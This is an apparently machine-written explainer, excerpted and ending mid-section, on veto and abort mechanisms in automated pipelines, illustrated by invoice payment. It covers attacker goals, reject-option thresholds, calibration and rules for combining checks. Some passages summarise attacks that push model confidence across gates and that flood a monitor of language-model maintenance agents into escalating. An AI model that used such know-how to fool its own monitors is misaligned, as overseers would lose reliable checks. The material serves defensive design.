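# Veto and abort mechanisms in automated decision pipelines under attack

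## What vetoes and aborts do, and how they are attacked

An automated decision pipeline takes in evidence, scores it, chooses an action and carries it out. Insurers use such pipelines to pay claims, network operators to block requests and factories to order repairs, often without anyone reviewing individual cases. Some of the chosen actions are wrong, so designers build in ways to stop them. A veto blocks an action before the pipeline carries it out, while an abort halts a process that has already begun.

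Vetoes and aborts both depend on checks, which are components that examine the evidence or the proposed action and can raise a warning. An attacker may get a bad action past these mechanisms, or may deliberately trigger them to stop a good one, such as a legitimate payment.

### One invoice on its way to payment

Suppose a company has ordered 100 office chairs at €80 each, and the supplier's invoice for €8,000 arrives by email. At intake, software extracts the supplier's name, the bank account, the quantity and the total. A scoring model then gives its confidence that the invoice is in order, say 0.93 out of 1. Next, checks compare the invoice with the company's purchase order and with the goods receipt, which warehouse staff enter when a delivery arrives. Accountants call this three-way matching. Microsoft's *Three-way matching*, training material for its accounting software, counts a difference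 between the billed and received quantities as a matching error. The decision step uses a confidence gate, a rule that pays the invoice automatically if the confidence reaches a threshold, here 0.80, and otherwise sends it to a clerk. Payment takes time because the invoice first joins a batch, which goes to the bank before the bank moves the money.

A soft penalty is a warning that lowers a score or confidence and that other evidence can outweigh. For example, if the invoice came from an email address that the company has not seen before, a check might lower the confidence from 0.93 to 0.85, and the company would still pay.

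Suppose the warehouse recorded only 90 chairs. Oracle's *Types of Holds*, the documentation of a commercial payables program, lists a hold that stops payment when the billed quantity exceeds the received quantity by more than a set percentage. With a tolerance of 5%, the limit is 94.5 chairs, so an invoice for 100 fails regardless of its confidence score. A veto is a warning that, like this hold, blocks a proposed action before the pipeline carries it out, regardless of the other evidence. *F-DACE* (2026), a design for retail decision support, calls this property "non-compensatory" and uses rules with and without it. The system abstains if the average of its evidence falls below 0.45, so strong evidence can make up for weak evidence under that rule. It also abstains if any single overlap or refutation score falls below 0.20, however strong the rest of the evidence is.

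A veto blocks an action but does not determine who decides next. Escalation does, by handing the decision to a person or to a slower, stricter process. Holds often combine the two. In Oracle's program, a clerk may release the quantity hold by hand, but nobody may release the hold that the software places when an invoice's total differs from the sum of its accounting lines; someone has to correct the figures and run the validation again. Microsoft's *Three-way matching policies* describes a setting that requires approval for every invoice with a discrepancy. These controls have to be built into the system. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists the belief that automated systems will pass unusual cases to people by default as a flawed assumption about oversight. It gives the example of a well-designed welfare eligibility system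 that alerts an operator when income records conflict with the income a claimant declared.

In a case that calls for an abort instead, all 100 chairs arrived, the invoice passed every check and the batch has gone to the bank. Then the supplier phones to say that the bank account on the invoice is not its own. It is too late to veto the payment, so the company can only try to halt it. Oracle's *How Invoice Holds Work* describes how a clerk can void the payment from the list of stop-payment requests and put the invoice on hold. How much that helps depends on how far the payment has progressed.

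### Errors, failed checks and safe states

A missed stop is a harmful action that the mechanism should have stopped but did not, such as €8,000 going to a stranger's account. A false stop occurs when the mechanism stops or escalates a legitimate action. False stops can happen without an attacker. SAP, another maker of accounting software, describes in a support article what can happen when a supplier's electronic invoice arrives before the warehouse has posted the goods receipt. The program compares the billed quantity with a receipt of zero, blocks the invoice, and does not try again once the receipt comes in. The blocked invoices pile up, and staff must reprocess them by hand. A forced stop is a false stop that an attacker causes on purpose.

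Checks can also break, for example when the budget database goes offline or the currency feed has no rate for the day. A fail-open design then lets the action proceed, while a fail-closed design blocks it. Oracle's program fails closed in both cases. It holds a foreign-currency invoice if it has no exchange rate and, where a company uses budgetary control, it holds an invoice if it cannot check the available funds.

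Failing closed makes sense only if the system can stop in a safe state, a condition in which it can rest without causing further harm. An unpaid invoice is close to a safe state because the money is still in the account and a clerk can pay tomorrow, though the supplier may charge interest or stop delivering if payment is delayed until next month. A half-finished payment is worse. If the company voids the payment in its own books after the bank has sent the money, the ledger shows an open invoice and the next batch may pay it a second time. An abort therefore has to bring the process to a safe state from whatever step it has reached, while a veto mostly leaves things as they were.

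### Where the idea comes from

Saltzer and Schroeder's *Basic Principles of Information Protection* (1975) is a well-known source for the preference for refusing by default, a principle it calls "fail-safe defaults" and credits to E. Glaser in 1965. A system should start from no access and name the conditions that permit it, instead of starting from access and naming the exceptions. Saltzer and Schroeder argue that people are more likely to notice mistaken refusals than mistaken permissions. For example, if a rule that pays invoices only on proof of delivery has a bug, it will refuse sound invoices, and suppliers will complain within days. A bug in a rule that pays unless it recognises a fraud will let fraudulent invoices through without prompting any complaints.

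That argument concerns honest mistakes and assumes that refusal is safe. Saltzer and Schroeder recognized that an attacker could also cause a refusal deliberately. They listed "unauthorized denial of use" among three kinds of security violation, giving the example of firing a bullet into a computer. They also saw that aborts are difficult, because withdrawing someone's access to a file while he is using it may severely disrupt his work, but letting him finish may be unacceptable.

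Industrial trip systems shut down a boiler or a reactor when a measurement such as pressure crosses a limit. Engineers commonly wire them so that the plant runs only while current flows through the trip circuit, which means a cut cable stops the plant. Voting among several sensors keeps one faulty instrument from stopping it. In pattern recognition, the corresponding idea is the reject option, which lets a classifier decline a doubtful case. C. K. Chow worked out the best rule for when to decline. The declined case must still be dealt with, however. The spam filter SpamBayes, for example, can label a message "unsure". *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) observes that users typically see unsure messages along with the good ones, so in effect the filter fails open on doubtful messages.

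### The attacker's two aims

Barreno and colleagues separate two goals for a security classifier. The integrity goal is to keep attackers from reaching the system's assets, which fails when the classifier misses a stop. The availability goal is to keep attackers from interfering with normal operation, which fails when it makes a false stop. The US standards institute still uses this division in NIST (2025), under the names "integrity violation" and "availability breakdown". In a decision pipeline, an attacker can aim to get a wrong decision carried out or to make the pipeline stop or escalate needlessly.

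The first aim is obvious where money is involved. To illustrate the second, Barreno and colleagues describe an unscrupulous merchant who wants a competitor's sales traffic blocked as an intrusion. With invoices, the attacker would be a rival who wants the chair supplier's bills held until the supplier runs short of cash. Nicolas Papernot, in *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018), adds that availability is meaningful only for a whole system, even where it depends on the integrity of one component. If nobody can guarantee the integrity of an intrusion detector, the network behind it may go down. A forced stop can therefore cause harm far from the check that triggered it.

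Tuning a mechanism against one of these aims tends to expose it to the other, as simple arithmetic shows for a single threshold. Let *s* be an invoice's confidence score without tampering, *t* the threshold, and *δ* the largest shift an attacker can cause. An attacker can get a fraudulent invoice through if *s* + *δ* ≥ *t* and stop a sound one if *s* − *δ* < *t*. At *t* = 0.80, passing a fraudulent invoice with *s* = 0.55 takes an upward shift of 0.25, and stopping the chair invoice, with *s* = 0.93, takes a downward shift of just over 0.13. Raising *t* to 0.90 adds 0.10 to the first shift, making it 0.35, but takes 0.10 off the second, leaving just over 0.03. Only a smaller *δ* makes both attacks harder, and that requires evidence the attacker has less power to alter.

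If ten checks can each veto a payment, a fraudster has to pass all ten, while a saboteur who wants to block the payment only has to trigger one. An attacker who can take a check offline can also block payments if the check fails closed, or get through payments it would have stopped if it fails open.

Recent experiments show both harms in typed decision models, which return one of a fixed set of answers with probabilities instead of free text. *JevAdvBench* (2026) put such models behind a confidence gate of 0.8 and attacked them. With four of the models, the service still automated most answers, but 17.9 to 33.3% of attacked requests ended in a wrong action. Three others became less confident, so the service could automate only about half of their answers. Because the comparison is between different models rather than settings of one model, it illustrates the two failures but is weaker evidence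 of a trade-off between them. Jev, the benchmark's main target, did badly on both measures.

*JevBreak* (2026) comes closer to showing how the aims connect. Attacks that failed to change the answer still pushed 66 to 91% of the confident decisions they targeted below a threshold of 0.85, which sent them to the review queue. An attacker whose fraud fails can therefore still force a stop. In 2010 Barreno and colleagues thought that attacks of this sort on learning components were uncommon, and suspected that someone with no influence on training would find easier ways to deny service. That reasoning is weaker when a pipeline sends its doubtful cases to a handful of people.

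*ConfGuard* (2026) reports the purest case of an attack that works by triggering the safeguard, in this case a monitor for language-model agents that plan machine maintenance. Inputs designed to trigger the monitor made the agent escalate 96.1% of queries in one setting and 98.8% in another. The agent dispatched no wrong repair, but the extra work fell to human planners. The paper attributes this vulnerability to using escalation as the response, and defends that choice by arguing that a planner needs somewhere to send uncertain decisions. It also notes that such an attack alerts the operator that something is wrong, whereas a successful fraud would have concealed it.

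An alert that a payment has been stopped helps only if people keep paying attention to it. According to Mastering SAP's *Use a Three-Way Invoice Control Assessment to Reduce the Risk of Fraud*, staff at many companies now unlock mismatched invoices by hand as a mechanical routine. A clerk who unlocks everything will also release an invoice that should stay blocked, and an attacker who can trigger false stops can make clerks fall into this habit sooner.

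### What the attacker controls and knows

What an attacker can do depends first on which part of the pipeline is within reach. The same foothold usually serves both aims.

| The attacker controls | To get a wrong decision carried out | To force a stop |
|---|---|---|
| One evidence field, such as the text of an invoice | Write a value that raises the confidence or satisfies a check | Submit a document in a rival's name that conflicts with the real records |
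| A sensor, such as the scanner that counts deliveries | Report goods that never came | Report fewer goods than came |
| One check, such as the comparison of bank accounts | Suppress the warning, or take a fail-open check offline | Raise the warning at will, or take a fail-closed check offline |
| The stop signal, such as the message asking the bank to halt a payment | Keep the message from arriving | Send one that nobody authorised |

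Access gets harder to obtain further down the table. Every supplier writes its own invoices, but very few outsiders can access the channel to the bank. Three-way matching relies on these differences in access, because the invoice, the order and the receipt come from different people. Saltzer and Schroeder called the general principle separation of privilege and compared it to a safe-deposit box that needs two keys.

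Some attackers interfere before the pipeline runs. NIST's list of attacker capabilities includes control over the training data, the model and its source code, as well as control over run-time inputs and the ability to submit queries. If the pipeline retrains on past invoices, an attacker who can add examples to them can shift later decisions in either direction.

Attackers also differ in what they know. NIST distinguishes black-box attackers, who know almost nothing about the model, from white-box attackers, who know everything about it, with a range of grey-box attackers in between. For a pipeline with a confidence gate, the useful distinction is whether the attacker knows nothing, sees the returned scores, or knows the thresholds. An attacker who knows nothing submits an invoice and waits. One who sees the scores can change one detail at a time and keep the changes that improve the score,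 which Barreno and colleagues call probing. One who also knows the threshold can tell when the score has changed enough. An adaptive attacker knows the defence, including its thresholds, and optimises against it.

Researchers disagree about how much knowledge to assume an attacker has. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, call white-box attacks impractical against the average company, since anyone with that much access has easier ways to do harm. They cite work in which attacks with partial knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, against 100% with full knowledge. Barreno and colleagues prefer to overestimate the attacker, and Saltzer and Schroeder held that a protection mechanism should not depend on a secret design. For thresholds, the cautious side has the better case, because an attacker has only one number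 to learn, whereas a model may have millions of parameters. Oracle publishes the form of its tolerance rules, and a supplier who has billed the same customer for a year has a fair idea of which discrepancies lead to a phone call.

### Random faults and deliberate attacks

Many pipelines have checks that catch typing errors, duplicate invoices and broken scanners. Saltzer and Schroeder warned against claiming that a system provides any security just because it has plenty of features like these to prevent mistakes.

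Random faults, unlike attacks, do not depend on the mechanism meant to catch them. If *D* is the distribution of ordinary invoices and *f* is the mechanism, the rate of missed stops is the probability that *f* misses a bad invoice drawn from *D*. Last year's records give a fair estimate of that rate if future cases come from the same distribution as past ones, which Barreno and colleagues call the stationarity assumption. In their model of an attack, the adversary chooses the distribution after learning what they can about *f*, so something like *A*(*f*) replaces *D*. Improving the mechanism does not change *D*, but it shifts *A*(*f*) to whatever weakness remains.

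Redundancy loses much of its value against an attacker. If two checks each miss one faulty invoice in 100, and their misses are independent, both miss about one in 10,000. But an attacker who finds one kind of faulty invoice that passes both checks can send it repeatedly, and the miss rate for those invoices is 100%.

Guarantees proved on clean data have the same limit. *ConfGuard* has a proven bound on how often its monitor will escalate, but the bound holds only for clean cases that resemble the calibration data, so the 96.1% under attack does not contradict it.

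Costs differ too. When a lender approves a bad loan by ordinary error, Raff and colleagues point out, the borrower may pay the money back or a court may compel him to. A fraudster will have moved it to a jurisdiction that does not cooperate, and the loss can be orders of magnitude larger. In their simple model, where every attack on an unprotected system succeeds, the expected loss per decision is

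*c*ₙ(1 − *p*)(1 − *A*) + *c*ₐ*p*,

where *A* is now the model's accuracy, *p* the share of decisions under attack, and *c*ₙ and *c*ₐ the costs of an ordinary and an adversarial error. Take an accuracy of 95% and attacks on 1% of decisions. If both kinds of error cost one unit, ordinary errors contribute 0.0495 and attacks 0.01, about a sixth of the total. If an adversarial error costs 100 units, attacks contribute 1.0 and make up about 95% of the loss, although the number of wrong decisions has not changed.

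## When declining to decide is worth its cost

A clerk's review and a wrong payment both cost money, so whether a pipeline should decide a case or escalate it depends on which costs more on average. Chow (1957) solved this problem for machines that read printed characters. He assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct readings, and looked for the system with the lowest expected loss.

In the simplest version, a correct answer costs nothing, an error costs 1 and declining to answer costs *c*. Let *p* now stand for the probability that the machine's most likely answer is right. If the machine answers, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so answering costs 1 − *p* on average. Declining costs *c* whatever the truth is. The machine should therefore decline when 1 − *p* > *c*, or equivalently when

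*p* < 1 − *c*.

If *c* = 0.2, for example, the threshold is 0.8. The machine doesn't need an exact value of *p*. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision, because both are above the threshold.

The cost of declining, *c*, must also be lower than the average loss from a random guess. With two possible answers that loss is 0.5, so Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) require *c* to be below 0.5 in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives the rule with a *c* that depends on the input, which suits a company whose clerks need two minutes for one invoice and an hour for another.

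### The threshold for an invoice

Chow's simple version treats all errors alike. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, give the form that works for any set of costs: decline when the expected loss from the best available answer exceeds the loss from declining. For a payment, let *B* be the benefit of paying a sound invoice automatically, *H* the harm from paying a bad one, and *r* the cost of escalating. Paying is worth *pB* − (1 − *p*)*H* on average and escalating is worth −*r*. Paying is at least as good if *pB* − (1 − *p*)*H* ≥ −*r*, which rearranges to

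*p* ≥ (*H* − *r*) / (*B* + *H*).

Setting *B* = 0, *H* = 1 and *r* = *c* gives Chow's 1 − *c* again.

Suppose a company gains $2 (*B*) from each sound invoice it pays automatically, and escalating an invoice costs $10 (*r*). If a wrong payment costs $500 (*H*), the threshold for paying automatically is a 490/502 probability that the invoice is sound, or about 0.976. If a wrong payment costs $50,000, the threshold rises to 49,990/50,002, or about 0.99976. The highest error rate the company can tolerate, (*B* + *r*)/(*B* + *H*), therefore falls from about 1 in 42 to about 1 in 4,167.

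The formula can also give the harm that an existing threshold implies. The gate in the chair example paid at a confidence of 0.80. With the same benefit and escalation cost, that threshold is right if a wrong payment costs 58. The invoice was for 8,000, so 0.80 was too low, although it can look cautious.

The cost *r* has to include all the consequences of escalating. If the clerk pays every sound invoice and the company still gets its $2, the threshold becomes 1 − *r*/*H*, which is 0.98 for the $500 case. If the clerk also lets half of the bad invoices through, escalation prevents only half of the harm and the threshold drops to 0.96. Careless review makes escalation less worthwhile without making the automatic decision any safer. All of this assumes that the payment has not started, since the cost of stopping midway depends on the step reached.

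### Coverage and selective risk

Two numbers describe what a threshold does to a whole stream of cases. Coverage is the share of decisions that the pipeline carries out automatically. Selective risk is the share of those automatic decisions that are wrong. If *g*(*x*) is 1 when the pipeline acts on case *x* and 0 when it escalates, and *ℓ*(*x*) is 1 when its decision would be wrong and 0 otherwise, then

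coverage = E[*g*(*x*)], and selective risk = E[*ℓ*(*x*)*g*(*x*)] / E[*g*(*x*)],

where E is the average over all cases. Plotting selective risk against coverage for every possible threshold gives the risk-coverage curve.

Suppose a model sorts 10,000 invoices into four groups by confidence: 6,000 at 0.9995, 2,500 at 0.98, 1,000 at 0.90 and 500 at 0.60. If these confidences are accurate, the groups contain 3, 50, 100 and 200 bad invoices, respectively. Escalating the least certain groups first gives four points on the curve.

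| Groups escalated | Coverage | Wrong payments | Selective risk | Extra escalations per error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 353 of 10,000 | 3.53% | – |
| 0.60 | 95% | 153 of 9,500 | 1.61% | 2.5 |
| 0.60 and 0.90 | 85% | 53 of 8,500 | 0.62% | 10 |
| 0.60, 0.90 and 0.98 | 60% | 3 of 6,000 | 0.05% | 50 |

The last column shows why escalation has diminishing returns. Chow proved the general relation in 1970, and *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) likewise concludes from it that declining to decide reduces error most at first and less as the desired error falls. An invoice just below the threshold has an error probability of about 1 minus the threshold, so at a threshold of 0.98 a clerk reads about 50 such invoices to find one error.

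With a harm of $500, the threshold is 0.976, so the company can pay the top two groups, which gives 85% coverage. The selective risk is then 0.62%, well below the tolerated 2.4%, because the threshold limits the risk of the least certain paid invoice, while selective risk is the average over all paid invoices. With a harm of $50,000, the threshold rises to 0.99976, which even the group at 0.9995 doesn't meet, so coverage drops to zero and the model can't automate any payments.

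*Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) reports measurements for an image classifier that was right about 95% of the time when it answered for every image. When it accepted only 80% of its answers, the error rate among those fell to about 0.5%. On 10,000 images, that would mean about 500 errors in all, 40 of them among the 8,000 accepted answers. The other 460 would be among the 2,000 rejected answers, so even with a gate this good, about 77% of the answers sent for human review would be correct.

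A company that cannot estimate the cost of escalation can set a limit on risk or coverage. It might cap selective risk and automate as many cases as possible or, if it has few clerks, fix the coverage it needs and minimise selective risk. Franc and colleagues prove that these approaches and Chow's lead to the same kind of strategy, which accepts cases below some level of expected risk and rejects those above it. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) credits Chow's 1957 paper with the optimal rule for both a capped rejection rate and a fixed rejection cost.

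### Calibration

The threshold formula requires a true probability, but a model outputs a score. The score is calibrated if a share *s* of all the cases with a reported confidence of *s* turn out to be right. If only 95% of the company's 0.98 group were right, the gate would still pay that group at the $500 threshold and lose an average of $23.10 per payment, whereas escalating would have cost $10 each.

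Calibration is different from ranking, which is how well the scores put likely errors below likely successes. A model that gave every one of the 10,000 invoices a confidence of 0.9647 would be perfectly calibrated, since 353 of them are bad, but a threshold could only accept all of them or none. The usual fix for poor calibration rescales the scores without changing their order, so it cannot improve the ranking, as *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) notes. Rescaling leaves the risk-coverage curve unchanged and only helps the company choose a point on it.

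*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that, because estimated probabilities contain errors, Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off between misclassifications and rejections. It proposes a separate threshold for each class. Hendrickx and colleagues prefer to derive the threshold from the model's true and false positive rates on data. Both methods need labelled cases that resemble future ones.

Language models add another difficulty, because designers may write the threshold into the prompt and leave the model to apply it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes telling a model to answer only if its confidence exceeds *t*, and scoring 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −*t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong answer. With *t* = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. This is the invoice formula with *B* = 1, *r* = 0 and *H* = *t*/(1 − *t*), which gives a threshold of exactly *t*.

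Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested an equivalent rule on 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of *t* = 0.75, all 12 scored worse than they would have by never answering. Adding a line that limited replies to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising *t* from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points, so the models were reacting to the wording and hardly at all to the threshold. Moon also told them the probability that a candidate answer was correct, so that they only had to compare it with the threshold. They averaged 0.037 in this test, on a scale where ignoring the rule scores 0 and following it scores 1.

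These are small models. Moon cites an earlier case study in which four frontier models did abstain more as *t* rose, though they too scored lower than constant abstention at 0.75 and 0.9. The threshold should therefore be applied in ordinary code outside the model, where raising it can never produce more automatic decisions. It still has to be calibrated, and a calibration may not carry over to new questions. When Moon calibrated an external threshold on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another, it did worse at 0.75 than the simple instruction about format, even with no attack on either set.

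### Checking a confidence of 0.99976

Suppose an auditor examines *n* invoices that the gate would have paid and finds no errors. If errors were independent and occurred at rate *e*, the chance of finding none would be (1 − *e*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below *e*, the auditor needs this chance to be at most 0.05, which takes about 3/*e* invoices.

The $500 threshold requires 124 invoices without an error, and the $50,000 threshold requires about 12,500. If one error turns up, the number needed for the $50,000 threshold rises to about 19,800. Even a model whose true error rate is a tenth of the permitted rate would have about a one in four chance of failing the $50,000 test by making at least one error in the first 12,500 invoices.

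The invoices must also come from the group that the gate would approve for payment. Strictly, they should come from the part of that group closest to the threshold, since a low error rate on many easy cases can hide a high one on the marginal cases. Someone has to check each invoice, which at $10 apiece would cost $125,000. The labels must also be more accurate than the model, and an auditor who mislabels one invoice in 1,000 makes mistakes four times as often as the model is allowed to. A company that handles 1,000 such invoices a month needs about a year to collect the sample, and neither the model nor the suppliers should change much during that time.

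A fixed rule, such as always phoning the supplier before paying a large sum into a new account, makes sense when an error would be very harmful and the error rate is uncertain. Automating a sound payment gains at most $12, the $2 benefit plus the $10 saved by not escalating. If the harm is $50,000 and the true error rate is 1 in 10,000, automatic payment is on average about $7 better per invoice than escalation. If the rate is 1 in 1,000, it is $38 worse. A few hundred test cases are too few to distinguish these rates, so a company that automated these payments would be risking an average loss of $38 per invoice to gain $7.

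The argument for declining to decide is stronger when the harm is irreversible. The formula treats one loss of $50,000 as equal to 100 losses of $500, which is reasonable for a company that can absorb either. But a company bankrupted by a single loss has no later gains to offset it and no chance to correct a bad threshold. A fixed rule does stop many sound cases, and if 9,999 of 10,000 are sound, nearly every stop is a false stop. However, the cost is predictable, at about $12 for each sound case the rule covers, and the company can limit it by applying the rule only to the few kinds of action that could cause irreversible harm.

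### When an attacker chooses the inputs

Calibration describes an average over the cases that normally arrive, so it may not hold for cases an attacker picks. If a false invoice scores 0.98, *p* is still zero, even if the model was well calibrated on last year's invoices.

Unusual inputs can get high confidence scores even without much effort. As Hendrickx and colleagues explain, most classifiers learn the boundary between classes and have no information about whether an input resembles the training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) proves that, for a common type of neural network and under a mild condition, moving far enough from the training data in almost any direction brings the confidence as close to 1 as desired. The theorem requires unbounded inputs, so it doesn't directly apply to images, whose pixel values have a fixed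 range.

An attacker can also corrupt a classifier's confidence ranking without changing any of its answers. Galil and El-Yaniv made small changes to images that raised the classifier's confidence when it was wrong and lowered it when it was right. In their strongest test, about 20% of the most confident predictions were wrong, though overall accuracy had not changed. They give the example of a lender that approves the applicants its model is most confident about. An attacker who wanted to bankrupt the lender could push likely defaulters to the top of the list, and monitoring accuracy alone would not reveal it. The attack requires knowing which of the model's answers are right. That is a serious obstacle for someone tampering with thousands of strangers' images, but less of one for a fraudster, who already knows that his own invoice is false.

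Making the classifier harder to fool does not necessarily improve the gate that decides when to abstain. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) compared methods that train image classifiers on attacked examples. Several improved accuracy under attack but ranked uncertain cases less accurately, so the remaining errors were more likely to pass the gate with high confidence.

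### The limiting case

Now suppose that the attacker can give any invoice any confidence score, so the shift *δ* introduced earlier equals 1. The attacker can then get a bad invoice past any threshold up to 1 and push a sound invoice below any threshold above 0, so the score carries no information about the invoices the attacker manipulates.

Let *q* be the share of invoices that come from the attacker, all of them bad, and assume that the rest are sound. At any threshold up to 1, the company pays every one of the attacker's invoices and loses *qH* per invoice on average. Raising the threshold only escalates more honest invoices. The company's remaining choice is between automatic payment and escalating everything. Paying everything is worth (1 − *q*)*B* − *qH* per invoice and escalating everything is worth −*r*, so automatic payment is better only if

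1 − *q* ≥ (*H* − *r*) / (*B* + *H*).

The same formula applies, with the share of honest invoices in place of the model's confidence. If the harm is $500, automatic payment stops being worthwhile once more than 2.4% of invoices are attacks. If the harm is $50,000, the limit is about one attack in 4,167 invoices. These limits assume the model makes no mistakes on honest invoices, so the real limits are lower.

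*ATRO* (Kato, Cui and Fukuhara, 2020) adds an attacker to Chow's costs by assigning each case the worst loss an attacker could cause by altering the input within a set limit. If the limit lets the attacker turn every case into an accepted error, the loss is 1 per case. Declining every case reduces the loss to *c* per case, which is less than one half, so the best policy is to decide nothing automatically. Theorems on rejection under attack concern what is possible when the attacker is weaker than this.

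Under some measured attacks, declining to decide when confidence is low can bring almost no benefit. *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports results for a confidence threshold set to reject at most 5% of an image classifier's correct answers. The threshold raised accuracy on clean images from 95.36% to 98.40%, but accuracy on attacked images was 0.22% without it and 0.18% with it. For a classifier trained to resist such attacks, the threshold raised accuracy on attacked images from 53.58% to 57.23%, so it helped somewhat where the attacker had less control over the output.

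Pang and colleagues also calculated the result if the gate used the model's probability for the true answer instead of for its own answer. Under the same attack, the undefended classifier's accepted answers were then 100% correct. No pipeline has the true answer when it decides, but for an invoice, a warehouse receipt that the supplier cannot alter provides part of it.

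## Lowered confidence and hard stops: how warnings are combined

The warehouse receipt is one of several checks, and a pipeline needs a rule for when they disagree. Suppose five checks give probabilities of 0.98, 0.97, 0.99, 0.96 and 0.02 that an invoice is sound, and the company pays if the combined score is at least 0.75. Whether it pays this invoice depends on how the pipeline combines the five scores.

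### Averages that outweigh a warning

The simplest rule is the linear pool, a weighted average with weights that add up to one. With equal weights it gives 0.784, so the company pays. It would pay even if the fifth check reported zero, because the other four contribute 0.78. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) counts this as a disadvantage, since no single member can veto an outcome.

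The logarithmic pool averages log odds instead of probabilities. If check *i* reports *pᵢ* and has weight *wᵢ*, the pooled probability *P* satisfies

ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = Σ *wᵢ* ln(*pᵢ* / (1 − *pᵢ*)).

The five log odds are 3.89, 3.48, 4.60, 3.18 and −3.89. The first and last cancel, the average is 2.25, and the pooled probability is about 0.905. This is higher than the plain average, which may be surprising because the logarithmic pool is sensitive to extreme reports. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) gives an example in which pooling 0.001 with 0.5 yields about 0.03, compared with a plain average of 0.25. The invoice differs because its four favourable reports are also extreme, while the 0.5 in that example is neutral.

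Statisticians developed pooling rules to combine the opinions of experts, and Genest and Zidek (1986) reviewed this literature in *Combining Probability Distributions*. In one such rule, the logarithmic pool, any member with a positive weight can veto an outcome by giving it a probability of exactly zero. The log odds of zero are minus infinity, which no finite amount of favourable evidence can offset. Any report above zero, however small, has finite log odds, and the other checks can outweigh it if their scores are close enough to 1. To bring this invoice below 0.75, the fifth check would have to report less than about 0.000065, or 1 in 15,500.

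| Rule | Combined score | Result | Fifth report that would stop payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.784 | Paid | None, since a report of 0 gives 0.780 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.905 | Paid | Below about 0.000065 |
| Logarithmic pool, reports limited to 0.01–0.99 | 0.905 | Paid | None, since the lowest possible score is 0.892 |
| Any report below 0.05 blocks payment | – | Blocked | Below 0.05 |

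A veto that takes effect only when a check reports a probability of exactly 0 is easy to create or remove by accident. If software rounds reports to two decimals, 0.004 becomes 0.00 and the check gains a veto. Programmers often limit probabilities to a range such as 0.01 to 0.99 to avoid infinities, which removes the veto. If one check reports exactly 0 and another exactly 1, the pool is undefined. A company that wants a check to have a veto should therefore write it as a separate rule, like the last one in the table.

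Whether paying this invoice is a mistake depends on how much the four favourable checks have in common. Suppose that sound and unsound invoices are equally common. If all five checks are independent evidence, the company should add their log odds rather than average them, which gives odds of 76,824 to 1 that the invoice is sound. But if the four favourable checks all read the same supplier's document, they may amount to a single piece of evidence with log odds of about 3.79. Adding the fifth check's −3.89 would then give a probability of about 0.47 that the invoice is sound, so the company should not pay.

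### An objection that grows into a veto

In ELECTRE III, a method for choosing between options on several criteria, an objection lowers the score at first and blocks the choice once the objection reaches a set size. *Electre Methods* (Figueira, Greco and colleagues, 2010) describes the family of methods it belongs to, which dates from the 1960s and has been used in areas such as water management and project selection.

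ELECTRE tests the claim that one option is at least as good as another. The agreement *c* is the total weight of the criteria that support the claim, with partial credit for criteria on which the option falls slightly short. Each criterion *j* can also raise an objection *dⱼ* between 0 and 1. The objection is 0 until the shortfall exceeds a first threshold, then rises in a straight line and reaches 1 at the veto threshold. The credibility of the claim is

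σ = *c* × ∏ (1 − *dⱼ*) / (1 − *c*),

where the product includes only objections larger than *c*. If the agreement is 0.8, an objection of 0.8 or less changes nothing. An objection of 0.9 multiplies the credibility by 0.1/0.2, which lowers it to 0.4, and a second objection of 0.9 would lower it to 0.2. An objection of 1 makes it 0, whatever the other criteria show.

In the chair example, suppose the claim is that the delivery is as good as the order. The company might ignore shortfalls of up to two chairs and set the veto threshold at 12. If the agreement is 0.8, a shortfall of 10 chairs leaves the credibility at 0.8, a shortfall of 11 lowers it to 0.4, and a shortfall of 12 lowers it to zero, so the gradual part of the rule covers only two chairs. If the agreement is 0.95, a shortfall of 11 has no effect. An attacker who can raise the agreement by improving the other criteria can therefore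 cancel a partial objection, but not a full one.

Anyone who adapts the formula should calculate the agreement from the same criteria as the objections. In ELECTRE, a criterion that produces an objection also lowers the agreement, so the agreement and the objection can't both equal 1. If a programmer uses the warehouse count only for objections, the agreement can reach 1. Even a full objection then has no effect, because the formula counts only objections larger than the agreement, and no objection is larger than 1.

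Figueira and colleagues show how a veto differs from averaging, using two options scored out of 10 on four equally weighted criteria. The first scores 9.5, 9.5, 8.1 and 5.4, and the second 8.3, 8.3, 7.3 and 8.5. The first has the higher average, 8.125 against 8.100, although it is 3.1 points behind on the last criterion. With a veto threshold of 3, they no longer accept that the first option is at least as good as the second. The order of the averages is also fragile, since raising the second option's third score from 7.3 to 7.5 reverses it. A weakness of the veto threshold is that it has no "true value" to discover, so the analyst and the decision maker have to construct it together.

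### Counting warnings

Many pipelines reduce each check to a yes-or-no warning and stop the action if at least *k* of *n* checks warn. Setting *k* = 1 gives every check a veto, while *k* = *n* stops an action only if all the checks warn.

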